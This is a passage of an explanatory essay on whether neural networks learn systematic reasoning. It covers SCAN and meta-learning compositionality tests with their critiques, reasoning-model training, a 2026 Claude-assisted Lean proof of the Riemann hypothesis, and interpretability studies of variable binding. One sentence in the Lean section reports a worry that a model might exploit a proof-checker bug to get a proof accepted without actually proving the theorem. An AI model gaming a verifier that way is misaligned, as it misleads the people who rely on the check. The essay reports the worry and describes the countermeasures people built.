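Such models explain how people can learn from a few examples, whereas networks trained by backpropagation typically needed hundreds or thousands of trials. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Fei Xu and Tenenbaum found that people who saw one Dalmatian called a "fep" tended to apply the word to other dogs. After seeing three Dalmatians called "feps", they mostly restricted it to Dalmatians, since three examples of the same breed would be an odd coincidence if the word meant "dog". But the infant model can learn the ABA rule only because its designers included "same as" among the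 relations available to it, so the model starts with the ability that Marcus said needed explaining.

In 2010 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published a statement from each side. In *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues argued that researchers should work from the top down, first asking what problem the mind is solving and what the ideal solution would be, and only then how neurons might approximate it. This approach lets researchers compare different ways people might represent a subject, such as a tree, a grammar or a set of continuous values. They thought connectionists commit too early to one kind of representation because they start from the mechanism.

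McClelland and colleagues, in *Letting Structure Emerge*, replied that the trees and rules of Bayesian models are useful approximations at best and often mislead. A tree of descent puts whales with cows, but someone thinking about how whales swim needs to group them with fish. A network can learn both kinds of similarity from the same experience without first choosing a form for its knowledge. They also thought that a theory must describe the mechanism, not just the ideal solution, to explain how knowledge develops and how it breaks down after brain damage.

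Each side had identified a real weakness in the other. The networks of the time learned too slowly to explain how people learn the word "fep", and the Bayesian models depended heavily on what their designers built into them. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013), Marcus and Ernest Davis also criticized the Bayesian models, arguing that the models' good fit to human behavior owed much to the choice of tasks and to assumptions that changed from one task to the next.

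The two approaches are also easier to combine than the exchange suggested. In *Modeling Rapid Language Learning by Distilling Bayesian Priors into Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), Tom McCoy and Griffiths trained a network on many small artificial languages drawn from a Bayesian model's prior. The network could then learn a new such language from a few examples, which an ordinary network could not do. It contains no explicit grammar, but its learning biases came from languages that a symbolic model generated. Marcus's objection to Seidenberg and Elman's teacher therefore applies here too, unless ordinary experience can give a network the same biases.

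## Lake and Baroni's tests of compositional generalization

Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn took it for granted that people have such abilities and asked what could explain them. Almost thirty years later, Brenden Lake of New York University and Marco Baroni, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, tested whether the recurrent networks that had come to dominate machine translation could do the same with a new word.

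### Jumping twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a miniature language called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "run after walk" becomes WALK RUN. No command is ambiguous, so a learner that knows what each word does can translate all of them.

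Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs, including versions of Elman's network and of long short-term memory, and trained each one five times.

| Test commands | Best design's average score |
| --- | --- |
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only alone | 1.2% |

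In the first test, the networks did more than memorize, since one trained on only 4 percent of the commands still got about 93 percent of the others right. But a command picked at random usually closely resembles some in the training set. In the second test, the networks were trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and then had to produce sequences of 24 to 48. They often stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni prevented that, the best design improved to only 60 percent.

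The networks probably did better on "turn left" than on "jump" because they had been trained to produce LTURN as part of longer sequences, in the answers to other commands such as "walk left". JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". Marcus's network, which had never seen an odd number, failed for much the same reason. Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training raised the score on the rest to 38 percent, and adding 32 raised it to 88 percent. The network was learning the uses of "jump" gradually from these examples, whereas a person would presumably need no such examples.

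Even the successes looked odd, because one network that had nearly mastered "turn left" could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

The "jump" test may be unfair because, as Lake and Baroni acknowledged, nothing in the training shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, therefore tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". They found considerably more generalization but still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. Bastings and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, raised the opposite worry, that a network could do well on SCAN without any strong ability to generalize. According to Vegner and colleagues, simple modeling tricks are enough to do well on it. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality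 decomposed*, report that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, though their errors followed no pattern and they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

### Practice in learning languages

One remedy that Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 was to train a network on many different languages, so that it learns how to learn one. They carried this out in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), where they wrote that they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge".

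Lake and Baroni call the method meta-learning for compositionality. Each step of training uses a small invented language with its own rules. A transformer with about 1.4 million weights receives a single input containing 14 commands with their answers, followed by a new command to translate. The same words mean something else in the next language, so storing the meaning of a word such as "dax" in the weights doesn't help. The network has to learn a general way of working out meanings from examples. After training the network on 100,000 of these languages, Lake and Baroni froze its weights and tested it on a language it had not seen.

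The answers in this task are rows of colored circles. In the test language "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. Three other words act on their neighbors:

- "fep" repeats the color before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "blicket" puts the color before it on both sides of the color after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "kiki" swaps whatever stands on its two sides, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

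The learner has to work all of this out from the 14 examples. One of the queries is "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The examples show that "kiki" applies last, so the first step is "wif blicket dax", which gives green red green. "Kiki" then moves the blue of "lug" to the front, so the answer is blue green red green. A fourth color word appears in the examples only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, but the learner has to use it in combinations.

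Lake and Baroni gave the same language to 25 people over the internet.

| | People | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one circle for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

An ordinary transformer trained on just the 14 examples got nothing right in ten attempts.

The close match between the first two scores is less impressive than it looks, because a fifth of the time Lake and Baroni had trained this network on the kinds of wrong answers people give. They chose that proportion to fit the accuracy they had measured in people. When they took only the network's single most probable answer, it was right every time. A rule-based model with the same tendencies to make mistakes predicted people's answers equally well. The network had a clear advantage only on a second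 task, in which people guessed the meanings of words without seeing any examples. The first experiment does establish that a standard network, with no symbolic machinery added, can learn to use new words in combinations from a handful of examples, which few people would have predicted from the 2017 results.

The method also nearly solved the "jump" test. A transformer got 99 percent of those commands wrong with the usual training and 0.2 percent wrong with the new training. To make many languages out of SCAN, Lake and Baroni had repeatedly shuffled which word went with which action, so the network practiced producing JUMP in every position in response to other words. The networks of 2017 had that kind of practice with "turn left" but not with "jump".

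The new method failed every time on sequences longer than those in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in a second benchmark. Lake and Baroni reported these failures and stated that the method works when a new language is of the same kind as the practice languages, but that practice alone will not enable a standard network to handle other kinds.

### A hundred new strings

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argued that the network failed even within that limit. They tested the version that Lake and Baroni had trained almost entirely on correct answers and reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the rules and examples of the test language but randomly generated 100 new queries, then ran each query with every possible assignment of words to colors.

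The network answered 51 of the 100 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under some, and 25 under none. Lake and Baroni's perfect score was based on ten queries. If those ten had been drawn at random from a set like this one, the network would have had about a one in 800 chance (0.51¹⁰) of answering them all correctly under every assignment, so they must have been unusually easy for it.

One query the network often got wrong is "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", with English words in place of the invented ones and yellow as the color seen only by itself. "Surround" works like "blicket", "after" like "kiki" and "thrice" like "fep", so the answer is three yellows, then red yellow red. The network got this query right only 46 percent of the time across all the assignments, although it could answer "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", which differs by one word.

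Its accuracy on this query also depended on which color was new. Lake suggested privately that the order of the examples might be the cause, so Goodale and Mascarenhas also shuffled them.

| New color | Correct, examples in fixed order | Correct, examples shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |

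Shuffling the examples helped, but the results were still far worse for yellow than for the other colors. The effect of order is a further failure, because neither the order of the examples nor the choice of color affects the rules. These are the most damaging results in the paper. Some of the wrong answers came from grouping the parts of the query differently. A person might make that mistake too, but would not make it more often because the new color was yellow.

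Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed what "thrice" meant. The practice languages had contained rules whose answers were two to eight circles long. Within that range, the network could learn to repeat a color, though less reliably for higher numbers of repetitions, which were rarer in training. It could not learn to repeat a color nine times, or once, which only requires leaving it unchanged. It failed even when the query was one of the examples, so that the answer was already in its input. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any rules whose answers were four circles long. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a color four times, although they had practiced with three and five.

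The limit that Lake and Baroni had stated covers the failures at one and nine repetitions. The failure at four is harder to excuse, because any learner with a general idea of repetition would fill a gap in the middle of the range. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new items, so their belief that people would do better is a guess, though a very plausible one.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also question whether "meta-learning" is the right name for Lake and Baroni's procedure, which they would call pretraining. The network that McCoy and Griffiths trained on artificial languages kept updating its weights afterward, so it could learn English, including words it had never encountered. Lake and Baroni's network has frozen weights and a fixed vocabulary of eight words.

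Lake and Baroni do not seem to have published a reply. In the *Nature* paper, they anticipated the objection about rules outside the practiced range but not the one about colors.

### Right parts, wrong whole

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Woydt, Wüst and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network's progress. They found that in 179 of them, the combination of rules had already occurred in training, if we ignore which word stands for which rule. The network could therefore score highly on those languages by recognizing a familiar set of rules and filling in the new words.

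The network did worst on a language in which it answered only 41 percent of the queries correctly. In that language, one word means "twice" and another means "thrice". The word for "twice" appears in only one example, where a color followed by both words gives six circles. Several other examples show that the word for "thrice" turns one circle into three, so the other word must double the number. The network treated it as another word for "thrice". Woydt and colleagues point out that the network has to answer in one pass and never checks a guess against the examples. They conclude that neural networks have not yet learned systematic compositional abilities and need symbolic representations to do so. The first conclusion is too broad for the evidence, which concerns one training method and small networks. The second may be right, but a network that merely needed more steps would fail in the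 same way.

In November, the Darmstadt group published its newest work, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026), which separates the failures that Lake and Baroni had already conceded from those they had not. The group trained its own copy of the transformer, which got 95.2 percent of the queries in the 200 languages right. But its accuracy fell from 98.4 percent on two-word commands to 64.5 percent on eight-word commands, although all these lengths were within the range it had practiced.

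In another test, the examples demonstrated two simple rules, one that swaps its neighbors and one that keeps them in order. Rules like these were common in training. The network then failed every query that chained the rules in the order swap, keep, swap. But when Willkomm and colleagues posed the inner part and the outer step as separate queries, it answered both correctly 98.8 percent of the time. It mostly answered the whole chain as if all three rules were swaps, though it had no trouble with a chain of three real swaps, which is just as long.

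This is probably the strongest evidence against the claim that the 1988 challenge has been met. The usual excuses don't apply, because the rules, lengths and examples were all familiar and the network could demonstrably handle the parts. Willkomm and colleagues trained each design only once, but a version that Lake and Baroni had released failed in the same way. Nobody has yet tested people on these chains, and people might also find some of them hard.

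The remaining experiments also suggest that the network fits new words into patterns it has practiced. It scored 95 percent when a rule combined two familiar features in a new way, but between 13 and 45 percent when a rule broke a pattern that all the practice languages shared, for example by putting the word for the operation first. The examples demonstrated both kinds of rule equally often. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) applied the method to visual puzzles, grids of shapes in which an object's shape or color determines how it moves or otherwise changes. Willkomm and colleagues report a similar result there, with accuracy on three-step combinations falling from 87 to 21 percent when the training no longer showed two-step combinations.

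Like Lake and Baroni's network, large language models can work out a new task from examples in their input without changing their weights. GPT-4 scored 58 percent on the 2023 task. Lake and Baroni took this as a sign that systematicity might still be a problem for such models, and proposed adding the kind of practice they gave their network to ordinary training on text. But GPT-4's successors can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and anyone with paper can solve this task one word at a time, so GPT-4's score is a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would do.

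### Behavior and explanation

All the scores so far measure behavior. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even perfect scores would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's question, because a network's systematic behavior need not explain why all minds behave systematically. A mind that stored every sentence of a tiny language as a list would make no mistakes, but the list would not explain why every mind has all of the sentences.

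Lake and Baroni do suggest an explanation, which is that practice makes minds systematic. Children get better at learning words as they grow, and people need years of schooling to become systematic in mathematics or logic. On this view, minds with such gaps do not exist because ordinary life trains everyone to combine words. Lake and Baroni admit that no child learns from 100,000 invented grammars, so the idea is still only an outline. The behavioral results are still relevant to it, because practice can explain systematicity only if it reliably produces it. A network that masters each part of a chain but fails on the whole is evidence that this kind of practice does not.

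A different way to look for an explanation is to open up a network that succeeds. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, trained a small transformer on a similar task, where it reached 98 percent on new languages, and traced how it found its answers. Suppose that the examples are A = red, B = blue, D = pink and "A S D" = pink red, and the question is "B S A". The network proceeds roughly as follows:

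1. It labels each color with the position that its word has in the question. A is third, so red gets the label "third", and blue gets "first".
2. It labels each color in the worked example with the position it came from. Pink came from D, the third item in "A S D", and red came from A, the first.
3. It reads through the worked answer in order. Pink carries the label "third", so the network looks for the color labeled "third" in the question and produces red. The next label is "first", so it produces blue.

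The answer, red blue, is correct. To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B inside the network. The part that selects the output then selected blue instead of red, as it should if it follows the labels. The swap did not change the network's complete answers, because several parts do the same job.

Unlike the scores, this is evidence about representation. "Third" works much as a role does in Smolensky's scheme, because any word can fill it and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The designers chose training tasks that reward this procedure, but they did not build it into the network. A network can therefore acquire something like variable binding from training alone, at least for a single operation.

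The procedure may also help explain the failures. It copies the layout of one worked example and puts new colors into it. That is enough for any single rule that the examples demonstrate, but no step feeds the result of one rule into the next. Researchers have so far traced such circuits only for individual operations, in small networks, and have not looked inside a network while it gets a chain of rules wrong. A network may also fail even when it contains the variables a task requires. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer whose activity contained the hidden variables needed for a new task, but which did not use them and failed. It succeeded only after its designers added a second network that received those variables directly.

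## Reasoning in today's language models

Lake and Baroni's network had about 1.4 million weights and learned only from invented commands. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly half a million times as many weights and learned from trillions of words of human writing. Models like it now write software and prove theorems. Whether they have learned to reason from data depends on what they learn from, how much help they get, and what happens inside them when they solve a problem.

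### How a reasoning model is made

In the first stage of training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Backpropagation then changes the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. A network that assigns "mammal" a high probability after "All cats are mammals and Felix is a cat, so Felix is a" has learned something about arguments, though nobody labeled the sentence as one.

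The second step is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. DeepSeek-AI (2025), the company behind DeepSeek-V3, described an unusually simple version in *DeepSeek-R1*. The model writes several attempts at a problem, working included. Each attempt earns a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its score is

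A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one attempt in four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token of the right attempt more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these scores. Because each score applies to a whole attempt and not to individual steps, a lucky guess after bad working reinforces the bad working too. Over many thousands of problems, training strengthens the habits that usually lead to right answers. When all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

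An experimental model called R1-Zero, which saw no worked solutions during this stage of training, improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on a math competition for strong American high-school students. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to check its work and start again when an approach failed.

Finally, the model can use tools by writing a request, such as a few lines of code, which an ordinary program carries out. The program then adds the result to the model's input. Nouha Dziri and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time. A model that can run a calculator gets all of these products right, even if the network itself can't multiply.

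Researchers disagree about how much the second step, reinforcement learning, adds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained this way did better than the originals when given one attempt at each problem, but the originals solved more problems when given hundreds. This suggests that the training mostly made the models quicker to find solutions they could already produce. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that much longer training does produce solutions the original model never finds. Both studies used models far smaller than those of late 2026, so neither settles how much reinforcement learning can add. But if Yue and colleagues are even partly right, the models had already learned much of their reasoning from text in the first step.

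### What the training text contains

A language model's training data are raw in that no linguist has divided the sentences into phrases and no logician has supplied the rules of inference. But they include textbooks, legal arguments, computer programs and proofs, in which people have already put their thoughts into symbols and arranged the steps in order, whereas NETtalk's input was only letters. A defender of the classical view can therefore say that the model learned from the products of symbolic minds.

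Marcus made a similar objection to Seidenberg and Elman's network. They answered that a learner need not acquire the rule its teacher uses, and that answer still holds. Training on text full of proofs makes reasoning easier to learn, but the network still has to acquire whatever lets it write a proof that isn't in the text. The objection is stronger against the claim that networks could have invented such reasoning by themselves.

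Language models also train on far more text than a person ever encounters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Alex Warstadt and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put the most a child encounters by age 13 at about 100 million words. The model's training text is about 110,000 times larger. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day over 50 years would read 2.6 billion words, so reading all of the model's training text would take about 4,000 such lifetimes.

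Warstadt and colleagues ran a competition to train networks on 100 million words or fewer. The best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, though the tests mainly covered grammar and the winning networks were trained on the same text many times. Elman's answer to Miller and Chomsky therefore looks better than it did in 1993, because a network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as much language as a child gets. Nobody has trained a network to reason like a mathematician on anything close to that amount. Children also see, touch and ask questions, so a word count understates what they have to learn from, but it is hard to see how any of that would make up for the lack of mathematical proofs.

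### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence that such training produces real reasoning is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought since 1859. The hypothesis concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

suitably extended to complex numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of s is ½. This limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the standard estimate is about 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that the error there is no more than about 550, with a similar limit however far one counts.

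On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on an analogous problem about curves. His argument relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, even counting repeated roots separately. If the polynomial vanishes ten times over at every point of a set, the set can have at most ten points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing ten times over, so mathematicians could not apply the argument to them directly.

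Alpöge had a simplified setting in which two different ideas, one of them new, worked together, and he steered the work toward the corresponding situation for the primes. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, operations that carry a function from one system of symmetries to another. Each lift would imitate one more repetition of a root. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts to deal with the primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that there were tens of such moments, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He also admitted to having little mastery of some of the mathematics the last part required. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, but he had little reason to play down his own part in solving the problem he had dreamed of since childhood.

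Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, did the checking. If Lean's library contains a proof of P and a proof that P implies Q, one can combine them into a proof of Q, and a small program called the kernel checks that the result is valid. The kernel applies the same rule whatever P and Q are, which makes it a classical machine of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. It does not choose which theorem to try next.

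A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) noted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would have to check separately whether this proof established the right one. The statement was safe from tampering because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described a formal version for Lean's public library, Mathlib, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement, that dozens of people compiled the code, and that several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

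AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Some of these checkers were written in response, including Breitner's, which comes with its own proof that it cannot accept a false one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran further checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the theorems proving the hypothesis depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

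It is much less clear what anyone has learned from the proof. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code and no readable paper. His announcement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is already 265 pages long, and 13 steps still have to be established in ordinary mathematical language.

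### Results with less guidance

Other results of 2026 owed much less to people than a proof with a gifted guide, which might owe nearly everything to the guide. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked Claude in August to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude failed, but it raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. According to TechSpot, the human input was largely encouragement, such as telling the model to keep going. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said the problem had needed a real new idea and that this result seemed to supply one.

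On October 6, OpenAI published 372 results on open problems from an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that a single AI agent produced almost all of them, each from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release within days in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI classed 63 percent of the problems as fully solved, and 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean. Three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 repaired, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders have to rely on its account of the rest.

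The most systematic count, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year saw more than four. Because counterexamples are sometimes easier to find by brute search than proofs, djbinder checked whether they made up most of the AI results. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples accounted for a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

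The Riemann hypothesis is good evidence that the models' success is not limited to problems that happen to suit them, because people had named it in advance as the test. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favorite trick, which replaces a geometric object with one from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had learned the trick from people. Recognizing that it would work on two unrelated problems is what mathematicians usually mean by good reasoning, and it is also a clear case of combining familiar parts in a new way.

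### The puzzles of 2025

Eighteen months earlier, the evidence had seemed to point the other way. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A simulator checked every move, so the researchers could see where a model went wrong.

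In "The Illusion of Thinking," ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less before answering, though they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. A version of Claude that could solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11, perhaps because examples of river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the internet. Marcus called the paper a possible knockout blow and pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with classical AI in 1957.

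Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test was faulty. He correctly pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models lost marks for not solving them. He also argued that a full list of moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would have exceeded the permitted length. That limit does not explain the whole failure, because ten disks need only 1,023 moves, which fit easily. Finally, he reported that models could write a program that prints the moves, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because many textbooks contain such programs.

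Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Once the researchers left out the river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travelers. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in short sections.

A sudden collapse can have a dull explanation. If a solver makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time, its chance of a perfect solution falls as follows:

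| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 6 in a million billion |

A careful person who knew the method perfectly would show the same pattern. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each call to the model proposed one move, and the system chose each move by a vote across repeated calls. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the task, so the result is little evidence about planning, but it shows that errors that build up over many steps can be corrected. Accumulated errors do not explain, though, why the models of 2025 stopped early or why giving them the method did not help.

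The models Apple tested in 2025 are now obsolete. Their successors routinely write programs to solve such puzzles. A proof in Lean is a far longer chain of steps than any in the Apple tests, and one invalid step would ruin it, but Lean's checker catches such errors, and the 2025 models had no checker. The Apple results are therefore good evidence about unaided networks of that year but poor evidence of a permanent limit.

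### Judgment without a checker

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but disputes most people's interpretation of it. He argues that current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. The proof also depended on the proof assistant Lean and on Mathlib, more than two million lines of mathematics that people had formalized over years. Other fields lack comparable tools because hardly anything in medicine or business can be verified so exactly. Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was achieved by brute force and led to little else.

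The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a language model that also writes software and answers letters. The point about guidance fits the November proof better than the August and October results. But Marcus's remark about verification is serious, because it applies to training as well as to use. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and where no program can check whether an answer is good, the reward has to come from a less reliable source.

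Epoch AI, a research group, has tested this side of reasoning with tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

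Hong's results are for the newest public models, so the test can't be dismissed as out of date. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that October's two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude improved a great deal in a few weeks and GPT hardly at all. Yet the two models are about equal on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, so skill at checkable problems evidently doesn't guarantee research judgment.

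A second test supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a technique for training AI and compared the gains with those from a recent human-developed method that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test used only one method for comparison and predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, the gains from a training technique can be measured, so a lack of verification can't fully explain the models' poor results. Each experiment also takes time and money, so a model can't try a thousand ideas as it might with steps in a proof.

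Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says AI may solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Nobody knows how long such a gap would last, but it means that "reasoning" in the everyday sense covers several abilities, some of which the models have acquired much better than others.

### Variables inside a transformer

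Test scores cannot show whether a model that reasons well has anything like symbols inside it. Researchers have begun to examine models' internal workings to find out, mostly using open models smaller than the leading ones.

Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of pattern that Marcus had played to infants. A model reads a few strings of the form ABA and has to finish a new one, as in "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe ...". In the open model Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, they traced three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words):

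1. Heads in the early layers mark each syllable by its relation to the others in its string. "Wo" and "ga" both get the mark for A, and "fe" and "ti" the mark for B.
2. Heads in the middle layers work on the marks alone. Having seen A B A twice, they predict that A comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers look for the item that carries the mark A in the current string and retrieve "wo".

To test this account, Yang and colleagues copied the activity of particular heads from one prompt into another with a different pattern, and the model's answer changed as it should if the account is correct. They found similar mechanisms in other open models. The mark for A works as a variable, because any syllable can fill it and the middle stage stays the same. The model learned these stages in training, without anyone building them in.

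In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that when a model reads that Alice lives in Paris and Bob in Bangkok, it adds a kind of tag to the activity for each name and the same tag to the matching city. When the researchers swapped the tags, the model answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok. Smolensky's tensor products also bound items to roles, but by multiplying patterns, whereas these models seem to add them.

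Both tasks are simple, and the small networks in Lake and Baroni's tests had failed when one result had to feed into the next. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), by Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière, studies such chains in a transformer trained from scratch on short programs. The programs had lines such as "a = 7", "b = a" and "c = b", mixed with irrelevant lines, and the network had to give the value of one variable. At first it guessed. Then it learned shortcuts that often worked, such as favoring numbers from early lines. It learned only later to follow a chain of up to four steps back to its source, using its internal activity as a memory to look up each variable.

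Something similar happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. It used the result of the first step as the input to the second, as structured reasoning requires.

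These tasks are all short and well defined, and researchers chose them partly because they can trace how a model does them. No one has traced a model's work on a real proof in this way. A model may use mechanisms like these for some steps of a proof and looser associations for others.

### Three readings of the success

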